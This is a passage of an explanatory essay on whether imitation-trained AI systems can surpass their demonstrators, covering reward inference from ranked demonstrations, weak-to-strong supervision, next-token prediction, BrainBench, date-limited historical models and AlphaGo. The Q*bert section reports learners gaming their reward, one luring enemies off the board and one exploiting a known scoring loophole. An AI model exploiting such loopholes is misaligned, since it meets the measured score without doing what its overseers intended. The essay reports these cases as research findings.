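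A clone that usually keeps a car on the road will leave it more often as its steering gets noisier, so the learned reward favours staying on the road. This requires the demonstrator to do better than random actions. The method can correct occasional mistakes but has trouble with consistent ones. If the demonstrator always drives with the handbrake on, random actions will sometimes release it. The handbrake will then be on more often in the less noisy, higher-ranked runs, so the learned reward may favour keeping it on.

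### How often the learners won

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. D-REX was tested on seven of the same games and two simulated robots, and it beat its best demonstration in eight of those nine tasks. The two methods learned from different demonstrations, so the table gives the best demonstration for each. The learners' scores are averages over many games.

| Game | T-REX: best demonstration | T-REX: learner | D-REX: best demonstration | D-REX: learner |
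|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

Plain cloning of D-REX's demonstrations beat the best demonstration only in Q*bert, so inferring a reward clearly helped. Rewarding survival helps in most games, so Brown and colleagues tested whether the learned reward did anything more. They trained another program with one point for every moment it survived, and D-REX did better in every game except Pong.

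The largest gains were in Q*bert, but they are poor evidence that either method inferred what the demonstrator was trying to do. T-REX's learner learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown, and its learned reward did not predict real scores well. D-REX's learner exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

On the simulated robots, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight combinations of robot and demonstration quality. In the eighth, a four-legged robot called Ant covered 7 units of distance, while the best demonstration covered 55. D-REX beat the best demonstrations on its two robots by 77 and 418 percent.

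Most of the demonstrations came from partly trained reinforcement learning programs, whose mistakes may not resemble people's. When T-REX learned from recordings of human novices, ranked by game score, it beat the best player in three of five games. It failed in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored nothing, and in Ms Pacman. Like Hero, these games involve navigating a maze while balancing several goals, so doing better in them is more complicated than doing more of what the better demonstrations did.

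In a separate test, crowd workers watched pairs of videos from the programs and judged which showed better play. They were right between 59 and 88 percent of the time, depending on the game. Using these judgments, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. On the robots, it won just as often when the recordings were ranked by the order in which a program had produced them while learning, which assumes only that later attempts tend to be better.

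Both papers report the best of three training runs, chosen by true score. That makes the methods look somewhat more reliable than they would be for a user who couldn't see the score. The demonstrations were also very weak. In Seaquest, the best one scored 600 and T-REX's learner scored 747, while another team's demonstrations for the same game reached 101,120.

Weak demonstrators are easier to beat in theory, too. If $J(\pi^*)$ is the best possible total reward and $J(\mathcal D)$ is the demonstrations' average, Brown and colleagues prove that the learner will beat that average if

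$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal D) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. On the right side, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is how far the learner's behaviour is from the best policy's, and $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. If each state is worth at most one point and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the highest possible total is 100. An error of 0.1 points per state then adds 20 to the right side, so the guarantee applies only to demonstrators who fall more than 20 points short. A learner may still beat a better demonstrator, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

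*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), a later paper that presents a competing method, argues that more noise may not steadily worsen performance in complex tasks, which would make D-REX's rankings, and therefore its learned reward, unreliable. It also notes that both methods fix the reward before practice begins, so the learner may reach states that the demonstrations never covered and where the reward is wrong.

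Both methods also depend heavily on practice. In the Atari tests, the learner played 50 million frames, or nearly ten days of play at normal speed. It had no access to the true score, so this isn't reinforcement learning on real outcomes, but it could learn what its actions led to, which a pure imitator can't do.

### Matching a demonstrator without settling on an aim

When the demonstrations fit several possible aims, a learner may not need to choose between them. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that sees questions paired with good answers, as a language model does when it trains on expert answers. A question can have a huge number of correct answers; a proof, for example, can be written out in millions of ways. A cloning method tries to learn which of these the demonstrator tends to give, although any of them would do.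 Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the true standard of correctness is one of a known, finite set of candidates, and they assume nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers.

Cloning works in their analysis if the learner chooses from a small set of policies that includes the demonstrator's. Without such a set, it can fail even when every demonstration is correct. Suppose an office either accepts only dates with the day first or accepts dates in any order, and a learner has seen only forms with the day first. Writing the day first is safe under both standards. But another policy puts the day first on forms the learner has seen and the month first on all others. This policy gives the demonstrations the highest possible probability, so the cloning loss can't rule it out, but it may fail on every new form.

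Restricting the learner to a few simple policies can make things worse. Suppose one standard accepts ten answers and another accepts eleven, they share only one answer, and the demonstrator always gives that one. If the learner assumes that demonstrators choose evenly among correct answers, the first standard fits the data better, because it gives the observed answer a probability of 1/10 instead of 1/11. If the second standard is the true one, the learner will then choose evenly among ten answers, nine of them wrong, and more demonstrations will only strengthen the evidence for the wrong standard.

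Joshi and colleagues propose an alternative in which the learner starts by giving every candidate standard a weight of 1. For each question, the learner gives the answer whose accepting standards have the most total weight. It then sees the demonstrator's answer, but never finds out whether its own was right. It discards every standard that rejects the demonstrator's answer and doubles the weight of every standard that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's.

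If all the demonstrations are correct, this learner makes few mistakes. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true standard, so after $M$ mistakes that weight is $2^M$. The total weight never grows, because the learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so the standards it discards weigh at least as much as those it doubles. The total starts at the number of candidates, $|\mathcal R|$, which gives

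$$2^M \le |\mathcal R|, \qquad\text{or}\qquad M \le \log_2 |\mathcal R|.$$

With 1,024 candidate standards, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, no matter how many questions it answers. A simple majority vote among the remaining candidates could make hundreds of mistakes.

The general guarantee also covers flawed demonstrators. With enough demonstrations, the learner's expected score is at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ below the demonstrator's. The learner achieves this without identifying the true standard, because it does nearly as well as the demonstrator under every candidate. But it isn't guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator. To do so, it would need to give answers that are better under the true standard, and the demonstrations may not show which answers those are.

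This method works without rankings or practice, but it requires the list of candidate standards, and a straightforward version has to store a weight for each one. If a neural network represents the standard, the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version for language models to future work.

### Weak teachers and strong students

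A chess master watching a beginner can often see what the beginner is attempting and do it better straight away, because she already knows how to play. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested whether something similar works for language models. To study how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, they used a small model in place of the human supervisors.

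They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much larger pretrained model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, and measured how much of the gap the student had closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

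If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 70 percent and the same student trained on correct labels 80 percent, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 recovered roughly half the gap on language tasks when it learned from a model at about the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80 percent of the gap when training also encouraged it to make confident predictions. The results were much poorer for reward modelling, which meant predicting how people would judge ChatGPT's answers, and no method worked in every setting.

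Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to abilities the student already has, so the labels only need to indicate which task to do. But training on the labels also pushes the student to reproduce the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from a theoretical analysis that the student shouldn't be trained too long on weak labels and that the teacher must be reasonably good. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. This fits the earlier point that a close copy can't be much better than its source.

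The student might copy fewer errors if someone removed the teacher's worst labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether a label is correct, and then kept only the labels it rated most reliable. On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, they tested eight combinations of teacher and student. Students trained on the trusted labels did about as well as students trained on correct ones in five cases, better in one and worse in two. Here are the results for the largest student in each of two model families:

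| Accuracy | OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before this training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Student trained on unfiltered labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Student trained on trusted labels | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Both students far outperformed their teachers before training on any labels, so most of their lead came from pretraining. The filter also has to be trained on questions with known answers. These can come from a different test, but the filter becomes less reliable when the task's format changes, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

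Weak-to-strong results therefore show that a model can outperform whoever labelled its examples, but not that it can outperform everyone it learned from. Burns and colleagues warn that their students' pretraining data already contained human-level work, which may have made the students' abilities unusually easy to bring out. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to bring out with weak labels. They also suspect that future models will represent human behaviour better than their students represented the behaviour of a small model, so a student with human teachers may copy its teachers' mistakes more easily.

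## How pretraining on human text differs from copying behaviour

The strong students in the weak-to-strong experiments owed most of their lead over their teachers to pretraining, which is itself a form of copying. Pretraining and behavioural cloning use the same loss, which trains the model to predict how probable each next step is given what came before, but they apply it to different material.

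| | Typical behavioural cloning | Pretraining on text |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | One person, or many people doing the same task | Millions of people writing about almost everything |
| What the record contains | Each action as it happened, mistakes included | Mostly finished text, often after editing |
| What determines the next item | The demonstrator's choice | The writer's choice, or a fact that the writer is reporting |
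| What is missing | Anything the demonstrator saw or knew that the recording left out | The same, plus most of the drafts, thinking and physical actions behind the text |

The range of sources makes it easier for a model to average out errors and to learn each subject from people who know it. Editing helps too, much as copiers in the tournaments benefited because other agents performed the best behaviour they knew. But a finished text doesn't show how its author worked it out. A textbook proof gives the steps that worked, in an order that may be unrelated to how anyone found them. A model trained on such proofs sees few examples of someone noticing that an approach has failed and trying another.

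Human text also leaves out most physical skill. A behavioural clone of a driver produces steering movements, while a model trained on a million bread recipes can write another recipe but has no data on how the dough should feel.

The third row of the table matters most for whether an imitator can outperform people. People copy down tide tables, football results and the output of pocket calculators, but nobody's judgement determined their content. A weak chess player can also post the moves of a grandmaster or an engine. A writer's ability is therefore not always a good guide to what a model could learn from their text.

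Suppose a hospital's records describe many patients with the same ankle symptoms. Each record gives the doctor's first impression, followed by the X-ray result. The first impression is a sprain in 70 percent of the records, but the X-ray shows a fracture in 60 percent. If the first impressions contain no information beyond the symptoms, the doctors are right 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 46 percent of the time.

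A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly gives the doctors' answers when it continues a record from the words "first impression". When it continues from "X-ray result", it writes "fracture" 60 percent of the time and is right in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of cases. If it always gives the more probable answer, it is right in 60 percent. Cunningham's example of a model that has read observers' records of Venus works in the same way. (The hospital's model might still be wrong about patients whose doctors never ordered an X-ray, since the records contain no results for them.)

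The model has outperformed doctors who, like the model, had only the symptoms. It hasn't outperformed the person who typed the X-ray result, who had seen the X-ray and was always right. In the earlier highway example, the clone failed because it couldn't see the tail light and the driver it was compared with could. With a written record, the relevant comparison is often with someone who lacks the same information as the model.

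### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) used this asymmetry in a general argument against the claim that a model trained on human text has no reason to learn abilities that humans lack. One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes and then the two primes.

Someone can write "3233 = 53 × 61" by choosing the two primes and multiplying them. A model that reads from left to right sees 3233 first, so it has to find the factors to predict the rest. If it guesses evenly among the 21 two-digit primes, its loss on the first factor is about 3.0 nats, while a model that can factor the number has a loss of zero. Training therefore pushes the model towards factoring, although the writer only had to multiply. If the writer had put the primes first, the model could have predicted the product by multiplying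 too.

The results section of a scientific paper has the same structure. The researchers ran the experiment and wrote down what happened, but a model that has read only the methods must predict the outcome. News reports are similar, since a reporter can describe an event nobody could have foreseen. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same argument with an example about doctors, and concludes that a model's ability isn't limited to that of the smartest people who wrote its training text.

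Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes and nonsense. Anyone can make up a string of meaningless words ending in "mongo", but assigning a 20 percent probability to "mongo" in advance would require a remarkable understanding of the speaker. Predicting a person's errors likewise takes a different ability from making them. He compares the predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

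This argument is only about what training rewards, which a model may not be able to learn. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT won't manage to factor large products. He also mentions hashes, which are codes that a computer can easily calculate from a piece of text but can't practically turn back into the text. Training on a page that lists each hash before its text rewards a model for working out the text from the hash, even though this is impractical. Time is also a constraint, since a writer may spend hours on a paragraph, while the network has a fixed number of layers in which to calculate each token.

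Yudkowsky also makes a stronger claim, that the training task is harder than "being an actual human". Several commenters on the post disputed this. One objected that human brains also learn partly by predicting their next sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Comparing the two tasks requires specifying how well each must be done. An ordinary person predicts well enough to live a human life but couldn't predict text as well as GPT-4, which couldn't live that life. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to rebut the claim that imitating human text can't produce abilities humans lack.

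The narrower version is sound. The loss doesn't stop falling when a model reaches human level, so training can keep rewarding improvements beyond it. Another commenter accepted that a perfect predictor would be extremely capable but saw no reason to expect a network of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, to come close. Only evidence from real models can settle how close such a network would get.

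A highly capable predictor might also be no more useful than the people it predicts. If it accurately continues an essay by a poor mathematician, the continuation will include the mistakes that mathematician would make. Users benefit from the predictor's additional ability only when the most probable continuation depends on the truth, as with the X-ray result, or when later training changes how the model uses its knowledge.

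### Better at prediction than people

Language models have been better than people at next-token prediction for years. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which 60 people read web text and repeatedly guessed the next token, seeing the right one after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29 percent of the time. GPT-3, released in 2020, was right 56 percent of the time, and even a model with only 125 million parameters beat every player.

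Practice made little difference. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they still scored between 26 and 32 percent. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models narrowed considerably. The odd way tokens divide text may have lowered people's scores, but it isn't clear how much, because this filter also removed many of the rare names that models predict better than people do.

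A second experiment asked how well people judge the probabilities of different tokens. Nobody can give a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so 54 participants saw two at a time and rated how likely each was to be the real one. In principle, such comparisons are enough to calculate the probability $h(y \mid c)$ that a person gives to the right token $y$ after a passage $c$:

$$h(y \mid c) = \frac{1}{\sum_x r(x,y \mid c)}$$

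Here $r(x,y \mid c)$ is the person's estimate of how many times as likely token $x$ is as $y$, and the sum includes $y$ itself. If the person thinks only two other tokens are possible, the first half as likely as $y$ and the second a quarter as likely, then $y$ has a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57 percent. In practice, the researchers estimated the sum from a small sample of alternatives that a language model generated.

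By this measure, people did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. Shlegeris and colleagues warn that the estimate is rough. Some participants found the scoring confusing, everyone had to choose from 11 fixed levels of confidence, and people are generally poor at stating probabilities.

The models in both experiments were trained only on prediction, so they were pure imitators that outperformed people at a task. But the people wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 did. To continue the sentence "Her favourite city is", a writer needs only one sensible city, while a predictor has to estimate how often people would name each one. A predictor may also need knowledge that doesn't improve anyone's writing, such as how often rare surnames occur or how a particular website formats its captions.

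*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model could predict tokens better than people and still plan badly, and that models may win partly because they store more general knowledge. A low loss can hide poor planning, because each prediction starts from the correct text so far. Suppose a model learns from written routes through a maze. At the entrance there are five corridors, only one of which leads to the exit, and after that the route has nine steps with no choices. Two models have learned different things:

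| | Loss per step | Reaches the exit at a temperature near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses the corridor, then follows it perfectly | 0.16 | 20% |
| Always knows the corridor, but gives each later step only 80% probability | 0.20 | 100% |

The first model has the lower loss and is right on 92 percent of steps, but it guesses on the first step, which is the only one that requires planning. A single average over all tokens can't show whether a model can plan or can only predict the other steps.

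The next-token game also never made a model continue from its own mistakes. A comment on Yudkowsky's post describes an argument by the computer scientist Yann LeCun that good predictors fail when they have to do this. If a model analysing a chess game wrongly writes that the queen has been captured, it treats the error as fact and moves further from anything a person would write. This is the problem of compounding errors discussed earlier, and again the damage depends on whether the model can recover. Another commenter pointed out that people also misread the board in the middle of an analysis, then notice and correct themselves. Edited text usually omits such corrections, so it gives a model fewer chances to learn them than transcripts of people thinking aloud would.

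### Predicting the results of experiments

To test whether prediction helps with anything people care about, researchers need a task that experts find difficult and a model trained only to predict text. The second requirement has become hard to meet. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post wrote in 2024 that the abilities of a model trained only on human text had become an academic question, because developers now add so much other training.

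Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested some models that still met it. They built BrainBench, which has 200 questions based on 2023 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. In each question, the test-taker has to tell the real abstract from a version that a neuroscientist altered. The altered version has the same background and methods but a different result, for instance because "decreases" was replaced with "increases" or the roles of two brain regions were swapped.

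The researchers measured the perplexity of each version (the exponential of the average loss per token) and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, rather than having the model write an answer. The models averaged 81.4 percent accuracy, while 171 neuroscience experts averaged 63.4 percent. Human accuracy rose to 66.2 percent when the researchers kept only answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise on the question. Guessing gives 50 percent, so the models' margin over chance was about twice that of these specialists.

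The base versions of the models, which had only been pretrained, did better than the versions trained further for conversation or following instructions. So the success didn't depend on human feedback, and the further training seems to have made the models slightly worse at this task.

A model could have seen the abstracts during training, so the researchers checked for signs of memorisation and found none. They also trained a fairly small model from scratch on published neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and every abstract in the test, and it still beat the human experts. This is close to a direct test of whether an imitator can outperform the people it learns from, because the model learned only from what neuroscientists had written. Under the grades of help used here, it counts as changed sampling, since picking the more probable of two texts is a form of always giving the most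 probable answer.

How the models did it is less clear. Their accuracy fell sharply when they were given only the sentences containing the altered results, so they were using the background and methods as well. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues suspect that results in neuroscience depend on many weak and noisy clues spread across the literature, which a model can combine because it can be trained on far more papers than any person could read. A question's difficulty for people correlated only weakly with its difficulty for models, at 0.15. The correlation between models was 0.75, so a vote among several models would probably add little.

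*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text in reverse order also excelled on BrainBench. This seems strange, because such a model meets the results before the methods. But the probability of a whole abstract can be split in either direction:

$$P(\text{methods}) \times P(\text{results} \mid \text{methods}) = P(\text{results}) \times P(\text{methods} \mid \text{results})$$

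A perfect predictor would therefore choose the same abstract whether it read forwards or backwards. The finding suggests that the models succeed by learning which methods and results go together, without needing to reason from one to the other in the order a scientist would.

BrainBench has limits as a test of scientific foresight. Models were given the experiment and only had to choose between two possible results. A journal had also accepted the real abstract, so a model might gain something from knowing what kind of result gets published, whether or not it is true. And because the human score is an average over individuals, the test shows that models beat the average expert, but not that they beat the best neuroscientist or a group of neuroscientists pooling their knowledge.

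### Models that stop at a certain date

A model that appears to anticipate a discovery may have been trained on text that describes it. Some researchers avoid this problem by training models only on text from before a certain date. Many of the earlier models of this kind were built for finance, where a model trained on accounts of a market crash is useless for testing forecasts of that crash. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, describes several families of date-limited models, including one with a separate model for each year from 1999 to 2024.

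Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, is probably the largest historical model with published results. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. They measured how surprising almost 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

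Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on text published between 1700 and 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*). They tested how well models predicted text about 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Historical models did worse on events after their cut-off dates, while a modern model did about equally well across the centuries.

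Such a rise would occur if the models couldn't foresee history, but also if they foresaw as much as anyone could. No amount of intelligence would have let a reader in 1930 predict who would win an election in 1960. Unfamiliar words such as "television" add to the surprise even when the event itself is predictable. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a classical Chinese model, notes that researchers need a control model to interpret these increases. A 2021 study cited in *Wieszcz-XIX* found that models do worse on text from after their training period and that making them larger doesn't fix this.

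Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on text from before 1931 could write Python, a language that appeared decades later. They gave each model a few example programs and 100 attempts at each problem. The historical models did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were either single lines or small changes to an example. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

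Nobody in 1930 had written any Python, so by one standard the model did something its sources had never done. But the prompt supplied the language, and a mathematician from 1930 who had seen the same examples could probably have made the same change. Allowing 100 attempts also helps, just as allowing two did in the earlier test example.

The harder question is whether a model could make a major discovery that isn't in its training text. Levine and colleagues repeat a suggestion by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to train a model on text up to 1911 and test whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. They don't report that any model has done so.

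Work on another model, GPT-1900, comes closer to this kind of test, but the model's training went well beyond imitation. Its developer pretrained it on 22 billion tokens from before 1900, trained it further on physics texts and then used reinforcement learning. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, it learned to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, and scored 0.58 on a test made for the purpose. Whoever chose those observations already knew they would overturn the old theories, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to work out which of many puzzling results were important.

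Later knowledge also gets into old text and is hard to remove. It often comes from modern introductions, footnotes and library stamps. An early version of talkie could list laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president, and the current one can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Even in a set of Chinese texts meant to date from before 1424, the developer later found traces of an eighteenth-century editor in 19 percent of the documents. But a few leaked facts evidently don't give a model a consistent picture of what happened. The Decoder reports in *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks ...* that talkie's answers treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

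Training the models to hold conversations can add more modern influence. During this training, Levine and colleagues used a current model, Claude, to judge talkie's answers, and a smaller version of talkie ended up writing in bulleted lists. The base models, which haven't had this training, are therefore the cleaner test, but they are awkward to question because they only continue text.

*Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark on how well models represent the past, shows how much this can matter. When the researchers scored models by the probability they gave to authentic answers, talkie's base model came first in every category, ahead of the modern model Qwen2.5 7B. When the models had to write their own answers, the order was reversed:

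| | Filling in missing text | Writing to a constraint | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 |
| talkie, trained for conversation | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3 | 13.2 | 25.5 |

The first kind of scoring favours talkie partly because of style. Modern models sometimes scored below chance on longer answers because they assigned low probability to old-fashioned wording, even when the content was right. BrainBench has less of this problem, since its two abstracts differ in only a few words. The second kind of scoring penalises a base model when it doesn't respond to a question with an answer. A base model's knowledge could therefore be much greater than its written answers show, but somewhat less than its probabilities suggest.

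These historical models are also weak by current standards. On a set of easy school science questions, TypewriterLM's base model answered 43.3 percent correctly and talkie's 55.8 percent, compared with 77.4 percent for a modern model with only 4 billion parameters. Poor scanning is part of the reason. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books. These historical models haven't anticipated later science, but because they are so weak, that is little evidence about what a much larger one could do.

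### A library or a learner

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that these models are a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and that it is a mistake to think of the models as intelligent agents. A later restatement, *AI as Social Technology*, compares them both with libraries and languages and with markets and bureaucracies. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, has contrasted this kind of transmission with innovation, which she thinks requires a learner to go out and discover something about the world, as children do.

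This view fits the earlier description of language models as social learners, which rely on other people to run the experiments. But a cultural technology can outperform everyone who contributes to it. A market price may forecast a harvest better than any single trader does, because it combines what many traders know. Someone who holds the cultural-technology view could accept the BrainBench result as another case of this, in which the model combined evidence scattered through the literature. The comparison with a library fits that result less well, because no book contained the result of an unpublished experiment. A reader would have had to work out a prediction from the books, whereas the model produced the prediction itself.

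In a passage quoted under Yudkowsky's post, the pseudonymous writer janus says that what a dataset can teach is limited by "the conditional structure of the universe" that its records jointly reveal, rather than by its most capable demonstrator. This limit is much higher than pooled knowledge because it includes patterns that nobody has noticed. Janus adds that these patterns may not be easy to extract. In the example of the planets, the records already contained the cycles, but a model would still have to find them.

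*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares next-token prediction to predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. If something close to next-token prediction can produce human understanding, we can infer little about how capable a model can become from the fact that it is a predictor.

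The analogy between pretraining and the brain is weaker when the brain can choose what to observe next. A child who wonders whether a cup will break can push it off the table, but a model in pretraining can only read about cups that people have dropped. People rarely write down outcomes that everybody expects.

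## What feedback added in systems that passed human level

A model can't try anything out during pretraining, but developers often follow this imitation stage with a second one in which the system makes its own attempts and gets a score for each. If they measured its performance before and after the second stage, the difference is roughly what feedback added. The clearest comparisons come from games. Most are older work, done by DeepMind and OpenAI between 2015 and 2022, but they are easier to interpret than most recent results because the teams also reported how well the pure imitator did.

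### Go

A network can learn to play reasonable Go from human games alone. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained one on professional games, and it chose the expert's move in 55 percent of positions, about as often as a 6 dan human player (a strong amateur). It beat the traditional program GnuGo in 97 percent of games without looking ahead.

DeepMind's AlphaGo started with the same kind of network. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes training it on 160,000 online games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan, until it predicted 57 percent of their moves. Without search, the network was rated 1517, while the European champion Fan Hui was rated 2908. By the standard formula, it would have beaten him about once in 3,000 games. It probably played worse than the weakest people it had copied, since its rating fell between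 those of the programs Pachi (2 dan, rated 1298) and Crazy Stone (6 dan, rated 1929). The strongest Maia chess model similarly fell short of the players it had copied.

The team then let a copy of the network play about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training made each move the network had played more probable if it won the game and less probable if it lost. Good moves in lost games also became less probable, but over many games good moves turn up more often in wins. After one day, the new network beat the human-trained one in more than 80 percent of games.

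AlphaGo added a second kind of feedback by searching ahead. Before each move, it simulated many continuations, checked how they turned out, and spent more simulations on the moves that did well. The ratings show how much this helped:

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Human-trained network, no search | 1517 |
| Human-trained move predictors, with search and simulated games | 2416 |
| The same, plus a network that judges positions | 2890 |
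| Fan Hui | 2908 |
| Full version running on many machines | 3140 |

The second version gained 900 points even though both of its move predictors were trained only on human games. But it wasn't a pure imitator, because it used the rules of Go to determine the winner of every simulated game. The network that evaluates positions depended on even more feedback, because it was trained to predict the winners of games that the reinforcement-learning network played against itself.

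The human-trained network was better at suggesting moves to the search than the stronger network that had learned from wins and losses. Silver, Huang and colleagues suggest this is because people choose a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The search can discard bad suggestions, so variety does little harm.

AlphaGo Zero, the subject of Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used no human games. It started by playing randomly, and its network learned by minimising

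$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term compares the network's predicted result, $v$, with the actual result, $z$. The middle term is the behavioural cloning loss, with the program's own search as the demonstrator. In that term, $p$ is the network's probability for each move and $\pi$ is the search's probability for the same move. The last term keeps the network's parameters, $\theta$, small.

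For example, suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 percent and move B 40 percent. The search runs 1,600 simulations, finds that A tends to lose, and tries B in 1,200 of them. The network then trains towards 25 percent for A and 75 percent for B. This improves the network, which makes the next search better. So AlphaGo Zero was largely an imitator, but the search it copied kept improving because each search could test moves against the rules.

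To compare this with learning from people, the team trained a network of the same design on human games and gave it the same kind of search. It predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, with 60.4 percent accuracy on one set of games, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of starting to train. Among AlphaGo's human-trained networks, small improvements in accuracy had gone with large improvements in strength. This no longer held once a program had learned to play well in ways that people don't.

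AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later favored some variations that nobody had known. This meets the strictest of the earlier standards, doing something that nobody in the source population could do, except that AlphaGo Zero had no source population. Human beginners learn early to read a ladder, a chasing sequence that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned to read ladders only late in its training.

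A program that starts from human games can still surpass the best humans. AlphaGo Master learned first from human games and then from self-play, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero later beat Master 89 games to 11. Human games may have held Master back, but Master also differed from Zero in using hand-designed board features and a different search method, so we can't tell from the match how much the human games mattered.

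### StarCraft and Minecraft

In StarCraft II, imitation took a program further up the human rankings. An early version of AlphaStar started with an agent that had learned only from human games. According to DeepMind (2019), this agent won 95 percent of its games against the built-in "Elite" opponent, which plays at around the gold level for a human. In the published results for the later version, quoted by The Register (2019), the agent trained only on human games ranked in the top 16 percent of human players, an agent from midway through training in the top 0.5 percent, and the final agent in the top 0.15 percent.

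Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports 90,000 ranked players in the region. By that count, feedback reduced the number of players ahead of AlphaStar from about 14,400 to about 135, so the final agent passed almost everyone except the very best.

The pure imitator ranked above 84 percent of players, but this isn't evidence of transcendence, because most of its training games may have come from players better than those it outranked. The rest of the improvement came from more than trial and error. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the agents trained in a league of competing strategies and counter-strategies, using data from human games as well as their own.

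Minecraft shows more clearly why feedback may need imitation first. Players start with nothing, chop wood to make simple tools, and use those to reach better materials. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (*Video PreTraining (VPT)*, 2022) trained a model on about 70,000 hours of online videos. The videos didn't record which keys the players had pressed, so the team first trained another model to infer them from the frames before and after each action. Training that model took less than 2,000 hours of recordings from paid players.

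The resulting imitator could chop down trees, swim and hunt, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After further imitation training on videos of the early game, it made 2.5 times as many tables but learned no new behaviour. When it was trained instead on recordings of paid players building a house, it learned to make wooden and stone tools, still without any reward.

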